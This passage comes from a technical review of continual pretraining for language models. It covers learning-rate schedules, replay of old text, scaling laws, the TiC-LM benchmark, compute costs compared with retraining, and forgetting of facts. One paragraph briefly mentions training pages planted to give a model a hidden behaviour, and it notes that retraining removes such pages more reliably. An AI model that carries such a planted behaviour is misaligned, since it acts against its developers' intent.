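Parmar and colleagues start the learning rate where pretraining ended, at 0.000045, and lower it along a cosine curve to a hundredth of that. They change to the second mixture when the rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, which happens after roughly 213 billion of the 300 billion tokens, or about 71%. Using the second mixture from the beginning scored only 52.8.

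Every warm-up NVIDIA tried lowered the average score by 0.6 to 0.9 points. This result seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' because the two groups had different goals. Almost all of NVIDIA's text came from sources the model had already seen, so it had less to gain from large steps than a model learning German. NVIDIA also decayed the learning rate further without re-warming it, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not test. A constant-phase schedule scored even lower than the warm-ups, at 52.8, perhaps because the model had already been through a full cosine decay.

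An update with a year of new text falls between these cases, so it makes sense to run short trials of both approaches, one starting at the final pretraining learning rate and one re-warming to half the original peak or less. NVIDIA's recipe is good evidence for saving the most valuable text until the learning rate is low, but it doesn't show how well a model learns recent events, because the researchers didn't test for newer facts or deliberately add newer documents.

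### How much old text to replay

Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. The table gives the final loss of their 405-million-parameter models on old and new text.

| Training | Weak shift: Pile | Weak shift: SlimPajama | Strong shift: Pile | Strong shift: German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
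| 1% replay | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% replay | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% replay | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| From scratch on all the data | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

The original model's loss on the Pile was 2.17. Training it on German without replay raised that loss by 1.39, which quadrupled the perplexity. Using 1% replay removed about half of that rise, and two thirds of the smaller rise in the English experiment. Adding more replay helped less and less, and at 50% the models learned noticeably less of the new text.

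Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% replay for the weak shift, in the English experiment, and 25% for the strong shift, in the German one. In the English experiment, the updated model's average loss on old and new text was within 0.02 of the loss of a model trained from scratch on all the text, and the update took half as much computation. In the German experiment, the two losses were equal and the update took 40% as much computation. These savings assume that the original model already exists.

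The 9.6-billion-parameter model gave a similar result for the weak shift. With 5% replay, its average loss was 1.89, compared with 1.87 for training from scratch, and its average score on 13 measures was 47.7, compared with 48.0. But the gap was large on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the model trained from scratch scored 37.8 and the updated one 28.8, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little text to do well on MMLU. They trained only one model of each kind, so it is unclear whether the gap would recur.

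Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of new text and can afford to train on 100 billion tokens in total.

| | 5% replay | 25% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Old tokens | 5 billion | 25 billion |
| New tokens | 95 billion | 75 billion |
| New tokens left unread | 5 billion | 25 billion |
| Budget needed to read all the new text | 105 billion | 133 billion |

Raising the share of old text from 5% to 25% displaces 20 billion new tokens, about a fifth of the new text the model would otherwise read. In the German experiment, this change lowered the loss on the Pile from 2.57 to 2.33 and raised the loss on German from 1.12 to 1.16, which is worthwhile if the model still has to work in English. In the English experiment, going from 5% to 10% improved the loss on the Pile by only 0.02. For a yearly update in the same languages, 5% is therefore a reasonable first trial. The developer should leave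 out old pages that the new text supersedes.

Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, compared replay with gradient alignment, a way of making each training step less harmful. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of text would move the weights. Learning from one batch helps with another if their gradients roughly agree, and causes forgetting of the other if they conflict. Gradient alignment favours weights for which the gradients agree.

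The researchers used a cheap method called Reptile. After every 500 batches, it moves the weights back most of the way towards where they were before those batches:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the earlier ones. Only a tenth of the movement remains. Changes that many batches agree on accumulate over time, while those that pull in different directions tend to cancel out.

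Their models read 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. These are the final losses of the largest model, with about 6 billion parameters, from the 2025 preprint:

| Method | English | French | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Reptile | 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| 25% replay | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 50% replay | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
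| 25% replay and Reptile | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 50% replay and Reptile | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Replay helped much more than Reptile, and the two worked best together. Adding Reptile to 25% replay gave a lower loss than doubling the replay to 50%, with almost no extra computation. The researchers added old text without removing any new text, which partly explains why replay appears more effective here than in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. Compared with training without replay, 25% replay took 1.33 times as much computation and 50% took twice as much.

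Abbes and colleagues conclude that a little replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that a larger model is better than a lot of replay. This finding is more useful to someone planning a series of models than to someone whose model size is already fixed. The preprint contains some arithmetic errors. For one smaller model, the table gives an average loss of 2.24, but the three losses average 1.90. Reptile takes little enough computation to be worth a trial, though a change of language is a much bigger shift than another year of news.

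### Predicting good settings from small runs

A full-size trial of every learning rate and replay share would cost too much. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to cheaper runs, that predict the result of a larger one. Wang and colleagues developed one that predicts the loss at every step of an update. Leaving out a small correction, their formula for the loss on old text is

$$L_{\text{old}} = L_{\text{same}} + B\left[1-(1+E S)^{-\beta}\right]\left(1-e^{-a r}\right)$$

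$L_{\text{same}}$ is the loss the model would have reached by continuing on its original data with the same schedule. The rest of the formula is the loss added by the new text. *S* is the sum of the learning rates over the steps so far, so the added loss grows with the length of the run and the size of its steps. *r* is the share of new text, and *B*, *E*, $\beta$ and *a* are constants fitted to the data.

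For models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the formula closely fitted the measured losses and predicted the losses for schedules that were not used to fit it. It also worked for Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight model. Meta has not released that model's original training data, so the researchers measured forgetting on a public web dataset instead.

The formula seems less reliable for small amounts of replay. With the published value of 3.238 for *a*, it predicts that 5% replay reduces the damage by less than 1%, and 25% replay by about 5%. In Ibrahim and colleagues' English experiment, 5% replay removed more than three quarters of the rise in loss. The datasets differ, but the gap is very large. A developer can use the formula to compare schedules but should test small replay shares directly.

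Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, predict the best learning rate and batch size. They train small models on the new data to learn how the best settings change as the loss falls. They then measure the existing model's loss on that data and calculate how much computation a new model would need to reach the same loss:

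$$C_{\text{pre}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{L_{\text{init}}-L_0}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

$L_{\text{init}}$ is the model's loss before the update, and the other constants come from the small models. Adding the computation planned for the update gives a total, which determines the settings.

For an 8-billion-parameter model and an update of 55 billion tokens, the method predicted a learning rate of 0.00005. At that rate the model averaged 51.3 on a set of tests. It averaged 51.0 at a rate of 0.00003, but only 47.6 at a rate ten times too high, and mathematical reasoning fell especially far. It is therefore safer to set the rate too low than too high.

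The theory behind the prediction is less convincing than the result. It implies that the model's original 6 trillion tokens were equivalent to only about 18 billion tokens of the new text, even though 82% of the new text was general material, mostly from the web. The method may work mainly because a wide range of learning rates gives good results.

Short pilot runs are a simpler alternative. *Thomson* (2026) tried several peak learning rates at each model size and chose the one with the lowest stable training loss. This criterion favors learning but doesn't account for forgetting, so a pilot run should also track the loss on old text. A short run may be enough to compare replay shares, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between them appear very early in training.

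### When to stop

With a cosine schedule, the developer has to decide the length of the run in advance, because stopping early leaves the learning rate high and misses the drop in loss that comes with the final decay. A schedule with a constant phase lets the developer decide later, but the decay still needs part of the budget, which for *Thomson* was the last 20%.

The latest checkpoint isn't always the best one to decay. Shopify's engineers had little data for their search task, and the model's search scores tended to get worse late in the constant phase, so they tested several checkpoints and decayed the best one (*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify*, 2026).

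Longer runs also bring diminishing returns. NVIDIA's recipe raised the average score from 48.9 to 55.0 with 100 billion tokens, to 56.1 with 300 billion and to 56.8 with a trillion. Parmar and colleagues think the later gains were small because the training data mostly repeated old documents. A developer with plenty of new text might gain more from a long run.

The loss on old text may never recover, however long the run. Wang and colleagues found that it first rises and can then fall below its starting point if the original training was short or the new text is similar to the old. If the model was thoroughly trained and the new text is very different, the loss stays above that point, and more training often makes it worse. They suggest adding the losses on old and new text, each weighted by its importance. If the old text matters enough, no length of run will improve the total, and the developer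 should leave the model unchanged and use retrieval.

### Signs that a run is going wrong

The developer should measure the loss on old and new text separately, using documents kept out of training, and run a few short tests of skills at regular intervals. A single average can hide a serious loss of old knowledge behind a gain on new text. These are the main signs of trouble:

- The loss shoots up and stays up. Narrow spikes often correct themselves, so the developers of *K2-V2* (2025) rolled training back to an earlier checkpoint only when a spike was wide.
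- The loss on old text keeps rising after the learning rate has passed its peak. Some rise during re-warming is normal. To find out how much, run the same schedule briefly on old text alone. If the rise is much larger with the new text, increase the replay or lower the peak rate.
- The loss on new text barely falls. The learning rate may be too low. In K2-V2's pretraining, the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the rate fell below 0.0000015, possibly because the steps had become too small for the computer's number format.
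- The loss keeps falling on the training text but rises on new documents kept out of training. The model has probably seen the same text too many times.
- Reasoning scores drop sharply while the loss on new text looks healthy. Zhou and colleagues saw such a drop in reasoning when the learning rate was ten times too high.
- The model gets worse at using long documents. This happened during the *Thomson* update, and the developers largely repaired it afterwards by merging models and with further post-training.

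## Continual pretraining compared with retraining from scratch

On general web text, a continually pretrained model can match a series of models retrained every two years while using less than half the computation. The saving shrinks if the developer needs new models less often, and a developer who needs only one model saves no computation. Retraining allows changes that are hard to make in an update, such as a new tokenizer. Better methods also keep reducing the computation needed to train a model of a given ability.

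### TiC-LM: eleven years of monthly updates

The most thorough comparison is *TiC-LM*, a benchmark by Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025). It uses 114 Common Crawl archives from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers trained their models on the crawls one at a time, in chronological order. They left out a quality filter that other developers use, because it had been trained on text from later years. They removed duplicates only within each crawl, since removing them across crawls might delete a page on which only a few important facts had changed.

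The models had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, and each run used a total of 220 billion or 440 billion tokens. The first 110 billion tokens came from the first crawl, and the rest came in equal amounts from the later crawls. In the shorter runs, each monthly update used slightly less than 1 billion tokens.

For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, with data ending in May 2013, in January of every odd year from 2015 to 2023, and in July 2024. They trained each model on equal amounts of data from every crawl available by its cutoff date. Each model used as many tokens as a 220-billion-token continual run had used by the same date, so the token counts rose from 110 billion for the first model to 220 billion for the last, and totaled 1.16 trillion. Between retrainings, the researchers used the latest available model in place of an up-to-date one.

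Some continual runs replayed old text. If the update for month *t* has a budget of *B* tokens and $\alpha$ is the share of new text, then

$$\text{new tokens} = \alpha B, \qquad \text{tokens from each earlier month} = \frac{(1-\alpha)B}{t-1}$$

If the 101st update has a billion tokens and $\alpha$ is one half, the update uses 500 million new tokens and 5 million from each of the 100 earlier months. The researchers also tried $\alpha = 1/t$, which gives every month the same share, about 10 million tokens each in this example. With that setting, less than 1% of each update is new by the end of the run.

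Each monthly update in TiC-LM raised the learning rate and then lowered it again. The best peak was 0.0001, a thirtieth of the peak in the original training. Ibrahim and colleagues had recommended much higher peaks, but their updates were hundreds of times longer. In some TiC-LM runs, the peak also declined from month to month along one long cosine curve.

### The regret matrix

The researchers tested models saved throughout each run on held-out text from every period. Some months are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss of a reference model, the one retrained in July 2024:

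$$R_{i,j} = E_{i,j} - E^{*}_{j}$$

$E_{i,j}$ is the loss on text from month *j* of a model trained up to month *i*, and $E^{*}_{j}$ is the reference model's loss on the same text. The regret is the difference, $E_{i,j} - E^{*}_{j}$. It is zero when the two models do equally well and negative when the tested model does better. A regret of 0.082 means that the tested model's perplexity is 8.5% higher than the reference model's.

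Three averages summarise the matrix for *T* months:

$$\text{backward} = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j<i} R_{i,j}, \qquad \text{same-month} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} R_{i,i}, \qquad \text{forward} = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j>i} R_{i,j}$$

The backward score covers text from before the model's latest update and so reveals forgetting. The same-month score measures how well the model has learned the newest text, and the forward score how well it copes with text from after its training. Here is an invented example with three months:

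| | Text from month 1 | Text from month 2 | Text from month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained up to month 1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Model trained up to month 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Model trained up to month 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The same-month score is the average of the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is zero. The backward score is the average of the three numbers below the diagonal, 0.05, and the forward score is the average of the three above it, 0.08. This model learns each month's text well but gradually forgets the earlier months.

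### Results on web text

These are the scores of the 3-billion-parameter models on the web crawls. Lower is better.

| Training | Tokens | Backward | Same-month | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 220 billion | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.161 |
| Half replay | 220 billion | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, declining learning rate | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
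| Half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, declining learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for every month, declining learning rate | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Series of seven retrained models | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training on new text alone gave the best scores on current text and the worst on old text. Replaying old text for half of the training data, with a declining learning rate, removed almost all the forgetting. On old text, this method scored within 0.001 of the series of models retrained from scratch, and it did better on current and future text. Li and colleagues also scored the Wikipedia pages and news articles in the crawls separately, and with those included, the method beat the retrained series on eight of nine scores. Giving every month an equal share of the training data preserved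 performance on old text about as well but included too little new text.

Two other methods added a penalty to the loss to limit forgetting. One discouraged changes in the model's outputs and made almost no difference. The other discouraged changes to weights that mattered for earlier months. It lowered the backward score from 0.082 to 0.055 but raised the same-month score from −0.011 to 0.011, so replay was clearly better. The smaller models forgot slightly more than the larger ones, but replay affected forgetting far more than model size did.

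The same-month scores favour continual pretraining partly because the continual models were updated every month, whereas the latest retrained model could be two years old. Retraining more often would close some of that gap, but at a much higher cost. Li and colleagues also report that a model retrained for a particular date did better than a continual model trained on the same number of tokens by that date. Continual pretraining did well in this comparison because it allows training on more tokens and more frequent releases, not because it learns more from each token.

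All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. The researchers also wrote factual questions, but the models answered so few correctly that the results were too noisy to use. TiC-LM therefore provides strong evidence about perplexity at small scale, but almost none about whether an updated assistant would know the latest news.

### Where replay helps and where it hurts

Replay helped on subjects where old text is still useful. The researchers tested the same models on accepted answers from two question-and-answer sites, one for mathematics and one for programming (Stack Overflow). They also used the manuals of two Python libraries and Wikipedia passages that had or hadn't changed. The table gives same-month scores for the 3-billion-parameter models. The continual runs used 440 billion tokens.

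| Test text | New text only | Half replay | Half replay, declining learning rate | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| NumPy manual | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch manual | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Changed Wikipedia passages | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
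| Unchanged Wikipedia passages | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.030 |

Replay improved the scores on mathematics and NumPy and worsened them on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. The most useful crawls for mathematics were from before February 2016. NumPy's origins go back to 1995, so early crawls contain plenty about it. Without replay, NumPy scores improved until 2016 and then began to worsen. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying older crawls uses tokens on pages written before it existed.

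These results weaken the case for half replay with a declining learning rate, the method that did so well on the web crawls. It did worse than the retrained series on the backward, forward and same-month scores for all four technical subjects, though it beat the series on all six Wikipedia scores. A developer whose users mostly write code could therefore choose the method with the best overall loss and get a worse product than retraining would have given them.

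One remedy is to set the replay share separately for each subject, for example by replaying old mathematics pages but not old programming pages. Li and colleagues suggested adaptive replay but did not test it.

On Wikipedia, the models often did best on a given month's passages after training on crawls from several years later, even without replay. One possible reason is that web crawls contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, as Cheng and colleagues found in their work on effective cutoffs. Facts that stay in circulation reappear in later crawls, so deliberate replay matters less for them.

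The newest retrained model also scored higher on general ability, averaging 50.6% accuracy on 22 standard tests that don't depend on dates. The best continual model averaged 50.1% and the one trained on new text alone 49.6%, although both used twice as many training tokens. To look for the cause, the researchers trained the checkpoint from the May 2013 crawl on all the later crawls at once instead of in order. It scored 49.9%, so some of the shortfall may come from the 2013 starting point rather than the monthly updates. The gaps are small, and repeated runs of the same method varied by about 0.3 points.

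### What the 2.6-fold saving compares

Li and colleagues report that continual pretraining needed 2.6 times less computation than the retrained series. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 3 billion parameters, 440 billion tokens take $7.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations and 1.16 trillion take $2.1 \times 10^{22}$. Since the models are the same size, the ratio is just 1,160 divided by 440, or 2.6.

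The larger figure covers all seven retrained models. A developer who wanted only the last one would have needed 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run. How many tokens continual pretraining saves therefore depends on how many fresh models the developer needs over the eleven years. If the retrainings are evenly spaced and the budgets grow steadily from 110 billion to 220 billion tokens, each model takes 165 billion on average and all seven take 1.155 trillion, very close to the actual total. The table extends this estimate to other schedules.

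| Models retrained, 2013–2024 | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the continual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in July 2024 | 220 billion | $4.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.5 times |
| Two, at the beginning and end | 330 billion | $5.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.75 times |
| Three, one every five or six years | 495 billion | $8.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.1 times |
| Seven, about one every two years | 1.16 trillion | $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.6 times |
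| Twelve, about one a year | 1.98 trillion | $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 4.5 times |
| 114, one for every crawl | 18.8 trillion | $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 43 times |

In this setting, continual pretraining becomes cheaper once the developer needs three models. Model quality differs between rows, because a model from a three-model series could be more than five years out of date.

The saving also required the longer continual runs. With 220 billion tokens, half replay did worse than the retrained series on eight of the nine web-crawl scores. Training on new text alone at that budget did better than the series on current text (0.027 against 0.037) but had a worse backward score (0.072 against −0.003). Using about a fifth of the series' compute is therefore an option only if more forgetting is acceptable.

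For a developer who already has a model, the comparison leaves out the original training, which is already done. In the 440-billion-token runs, two years of monthly updates took at most about 70 billion tokens, about a third of the 220 billion used for the model retrained in July 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single large update took about half as much training as starting from scratch. None of these figures includes post-training, which a developer has to redo at least partly in either case.

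### Updating the same model through several versions

A developer who keeps updating one model has to keep it easy to train. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Rate Path Switching Training Paradigm for Version Updates*, studied this with four versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Each version added 10.5 billion tokens of English and Chinese text. Retraining meant starting from scratch on all the text collected so far, so the fourth version was trained on 42 billion tokens. Ordinary continual pretraining trained the previous version on only the new text, raising the learning rate back to its maximum and lowering it again for each update.

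Ordinary updates fell further behind retraining from scratch with each version, probably because each update started from a checkpoint saved after the learning rate had fallen. Path switching, a form of the constant-phase schedule, is meant to fix this. The main copy of the model trains on all of the new text at the maximum learning rate. Partway through, a copy for release branches off and trains on the rest of the new text with a falling rate.

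The table shows perplexity on held-out text. The Knee schedule keeps the learning rate high for longer than the cosine schedule, then lowers it near the end.

| Method | Total computation | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, cosine schedule | 100% | 20.84 | 19.28 | 18.36 |
| Retraining, Knee schedule | 100% | 20.22 | 18.80 | 17.98 |
| Ordinary updates, cosine schedule | 40% | 21.11 | 19.70 | 18.87 |
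| Path switching, cosine schedule | 58% | 20.13 | 18.81 | 18.09 |

Path switching performs about as well as retraining from scratch and uses less computation. It seems to beat retraining with the cosine schedule while using 58% of the computation, but by the fourth version, retraining with the Knee schedule does better than path switching. Most of the apparent advantage over retraining therefore comes from keeping the learning rate high for longer, which a developer can also do when starting from scratch. The advantage over retraining with a cosine schedule also shrinks as models grow. At the fourth version it was 0.46 for a model with 203 million parameters, but with 3.1 billion parameters path switching was behind by 0.02.

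That cost advantage grows with the number of versions. If each version adds *T* steps' worth of new text, the total number of steps for *V* versions is

$$C_{\text{retrain}} = \frac{V(V+1)}{2}\,T, \qquad C_{\text{update}} = VT, \qquad C_{\text{switch}} = (1+d)VT - dT$$

where *d* is the share of each update during which the learning rate falls, 0.6 in the main experiments. Path switching trains on that share twice, once on each copy, except for the last version. For four versions the totals are 10*T*, 4*T* and 5.8*T*. For ten they are 55*T*, 10*T* and 15.4*T*, so path switching would take 28% of the computation for retraining.

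The formula for retraining assumes that every new version reads the entire growing collection. If each new model instead trained on a fixed number of tokens, sampled from old and new text, total compute would grow in proportion to the number of versions, and the saving from continual pretraining would stop growing. The experiment also provides little evidence about keeping up with events, because the four portions of text were random samples of one collection. The later portions were no newer than the earlier ones, and there was no change of subject to cause forgetting. The models' scores on standard tests are not informative either, since their MMLU scores were all between 22 and 25, about what guessing would give.

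### What only a fresh start allows

A continually pretrained model keeps most of the old model's design, including the number and size of its layers. Developers can change some parts and recover the lost performance with more training, but a substantially different architecture usually requires training from scratch.

The tokenizer is similarly hard to replace. A model learns a vector for every token in its vocabulary, so with a new vocabulary, many tokens have no learned vector, and text that the model used to handle well is split into unfamiliar pieces. But the old tokenizer may split new names and technical terms into many tokens, which makes text containing them slower and more expensive to process. Li and colleagues used the same tokenizer for all eleven years and list this among the benchmark's limitations.

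Retraining also lets a developer apply current data filters to older text. With continual pretraining, the developer can use better new documents and choose better old ones for replay, but the model has already learned from whatever the old filters missed.

The same is true of data that a developer later has to remove. A company may discover that its corpus contains private medical records, or pages that someone wrote to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Deleting this data from the corpus keeps it out of future training but doesn't undo its effect on the existing weights. Further training may weaken that effect, but the company would have to test for what remains and could easily miss something. Retraining from scratch without the data is much safer.

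In TiC-LM, all seven retrained models had the same design, tokenizer and text preparation as the continually pretrained ones. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the update method, but it understates the benefit of retraining for a developer who has improved all three since training the original model.

### The falling cost of a new model

Retraining also takes less computation as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the amount needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

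They first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Their statistical model estimates how difficult each test is, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. They then related ability, *A*, to the number of training operations, *F*:

$$A = k \ln F + b$$

*k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences between them mainly reflect computation. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and $e^{0.297/0.168}$ is about 6.

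The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. The yearly gain is fivefold using the first Llama family, fourfold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. If we also allow for statistical error, the range is from no gain to 50-fold.

Even the lower central estimates would soon make an old model expensive to maintain. Suppose that retraining with the original methods would take ten times as much computation as an update. If methods improve *g* times a year, the two costs become equal after

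$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

years. That is about 15 months at six times a year, 20 months at four times and nine months at 20 times. A developer with no better methods than before would never reach that point.

This calculation favours retraining too much, because some of the improvement doesn't require a new base model. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which a developer can also apply to an updated base model. The updated model also benefits from better training data. Counting only the improvements that require a new base model would put the break-even point later than this calculation does.

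Training a leading model appears to take less computation than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026) states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. That figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post about the announcement. The $6ND$ formula gives about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, so most of the 2026 Claude models took less than three times as much computation.

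Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, which supports the direction of Ho and colleagues' estimate but not its exact size. Other laboratories may need more computation than Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors.

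### What developers do

Developers seldom reveal whether a new model started from random weights. Wang and colleagues list Llama, GLM and Baichuan, which are older models with published details, as families that their makers retrained from scratch for new versions. Li and colleagues also describe training from scratch on many web crawls together as the usual practice. In the best-documented cases of continual pretraining, such as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and NVIDIA's 15-billion-parameter model, developers mainly aimed to improve a model's skills rather than update its knowledge.

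The evidence for current commercial models is indirect. Claude Fable 5 has a cutoff of January 2026, and Fable 5.1, released less than three months later, has a cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic may have continued training an existing base model on five more months of text, or it may have started a new model much earlier and added the latest text near the end of the run. The dates fit both explanations, and Anthropic has not said which is correct. The cutoff shared by its four current models is equally ambiguous, because the company could have trained separate models on the same text.

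Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, while their scores on Anthropic's ability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic kept one base model and improved the post-training, but this is an inference, since two separately trained models can have the same loss. If it is right, a new version may have better skills without newer knowledge, so customers have to check the knowledge cutoff separately.

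More recent figures favour replacing base models often. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, perplexity drops by 14% a year. The figures don't show which models were trained from scratch, and a test on code can't measure knowledge of current events. But they suggest that keeping an old base model now means giving up much more than it would have two years ago.

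Few people who use open-weight models can afford to train a large model from scratch, so their usual alternative to continual pretraining is to switch to a newer model that someone else has trained. Switching avoids almost all the cost of pretraining, but they have to repeat their own fine-tuning and tests, and the new model's cutoff may still be too early for their purpose. Continual pretraining makes most sense for them when no available model covers the newer text they need and the collection is too large or varied for retrieval.

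## What an update makes a model forget

Continual pretraining on broad, varied web text seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly, although it turns many correct answers into wrong ones. Training repeatedly on a small set of pages does much more damage. In controlled tests, replaying earlier training data prevents most of the loss, while penalizing changes to the weights prevents little of it.

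### Keeping, replacing and adding facts

An update aims to keep the facts that are still true, replace those that have changed, and add new ones. Jang, Ye and colleagues set out these three aims in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) and wrote gap-filling questions for each. They tested a T5 model with 737 million parameters, trained on web pages from April 2019 and a May 2020 copy of Wikipedia. They updated it with four passes through 168 million tokens of more recent news. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

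| Method | Unchanged facts | Replaced facts | New facts | Ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary continual pretraining | 12.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 1.08 |
| Penalty on changing the weights | 13.2 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| Replay | 13.9 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.74 |
| LoRA | 16.6 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Extra encoder added to the network | 20.3 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 0.28 |

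The ratio divides the fall on unchanged facts by the combined rise on the other two sets. For ordinary continual pretraining, it is

$$\frac{24.17-12.89}{(10.17-1.62)+(3.77-1.88)} = \frac{11.28}{10.44} = 1.08$$

A ratio above 1 means the model lost more points than it gained. It isn't a count of facts, because the three sets of questions differ in size and difficulty.

Ordinary training made the model forget almost half of the unchanged facts it had known. Replay had the worst ratio, but it preserved slightly more unchanged facts than ordinary training. It was weak at learning replaced facts, probably because the replayed text kept repeating the outdated answers. The replay was also limited, because it used random samples from an enormous corpus and their share of the training text fell to zero during the run.

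The methods with the best ratios froze part of the original network and trained added weights, but this makes the network larger. With the extra encoder, each further update adds about 36 million parameters.

Repeating the same articles made the model forget more. When Jang and colleagues trained it on about a twentieth of the news for eight passes, its score on unchanged facts fell to 9.7%, although this run had only a tenth as many training steps. Splitting an update into two rounds also increased forgetting. The score was 11.9% after one round on a tenth of the news, but 9.4% after two rounds that covered the same articles in date order.

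### Why learning one fact disturbs another

The three aims conflict because many facts share the same weights. Take one layer of the network as a lookup table, as ROME does, with weights *W* that turn an input vector *k* into an output *Wk*. Suppose a training step has to move the output for *k* in the direction *e*. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the table by

$$\Delta W = \eta\, e\, k^{\top}$$

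For a different question with input $k'$, the output then moves too:

$$\Delta W\, k' = \eta\,(k^{\top}k')\,e$$

The size of this side effect depends on $k^{\top}k'$, the overlap between the two inputs. If the overlap is zero, the second answer doesn't change. Questions about the same company overlap because they contain its name, so teaching the model who now runs the company also affects its answer to "Who founded the company?", which should stay the same.

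A single small change to a model's weights rarely alters an answer, but an update makes millions of them. Öncel and colleagues point out that ordinary continual pretraining has no way to distinguish the directions in weight space that hold old knowledge from those that are free to change.

### Six models updated with newer web text

The most encouraging evidence comes from Öncel and colleagues, who updated six open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Five had a cutoff of December 2023, and the sixth, Gemma 3 1B, had a cutoff of August 2024. They trained each model on text crawled between its cutoff and mid-2025, taken from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a filter has rated as educational. The main runs made a single pass through 6 billion tokens, with no deliberate replay.

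The researchers then asked the models Daily Oracle questions about news from before and after the cutoff. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a model that favours one answer scores poorly. The last column of the table shows how many answers changed per 1,000 true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff.

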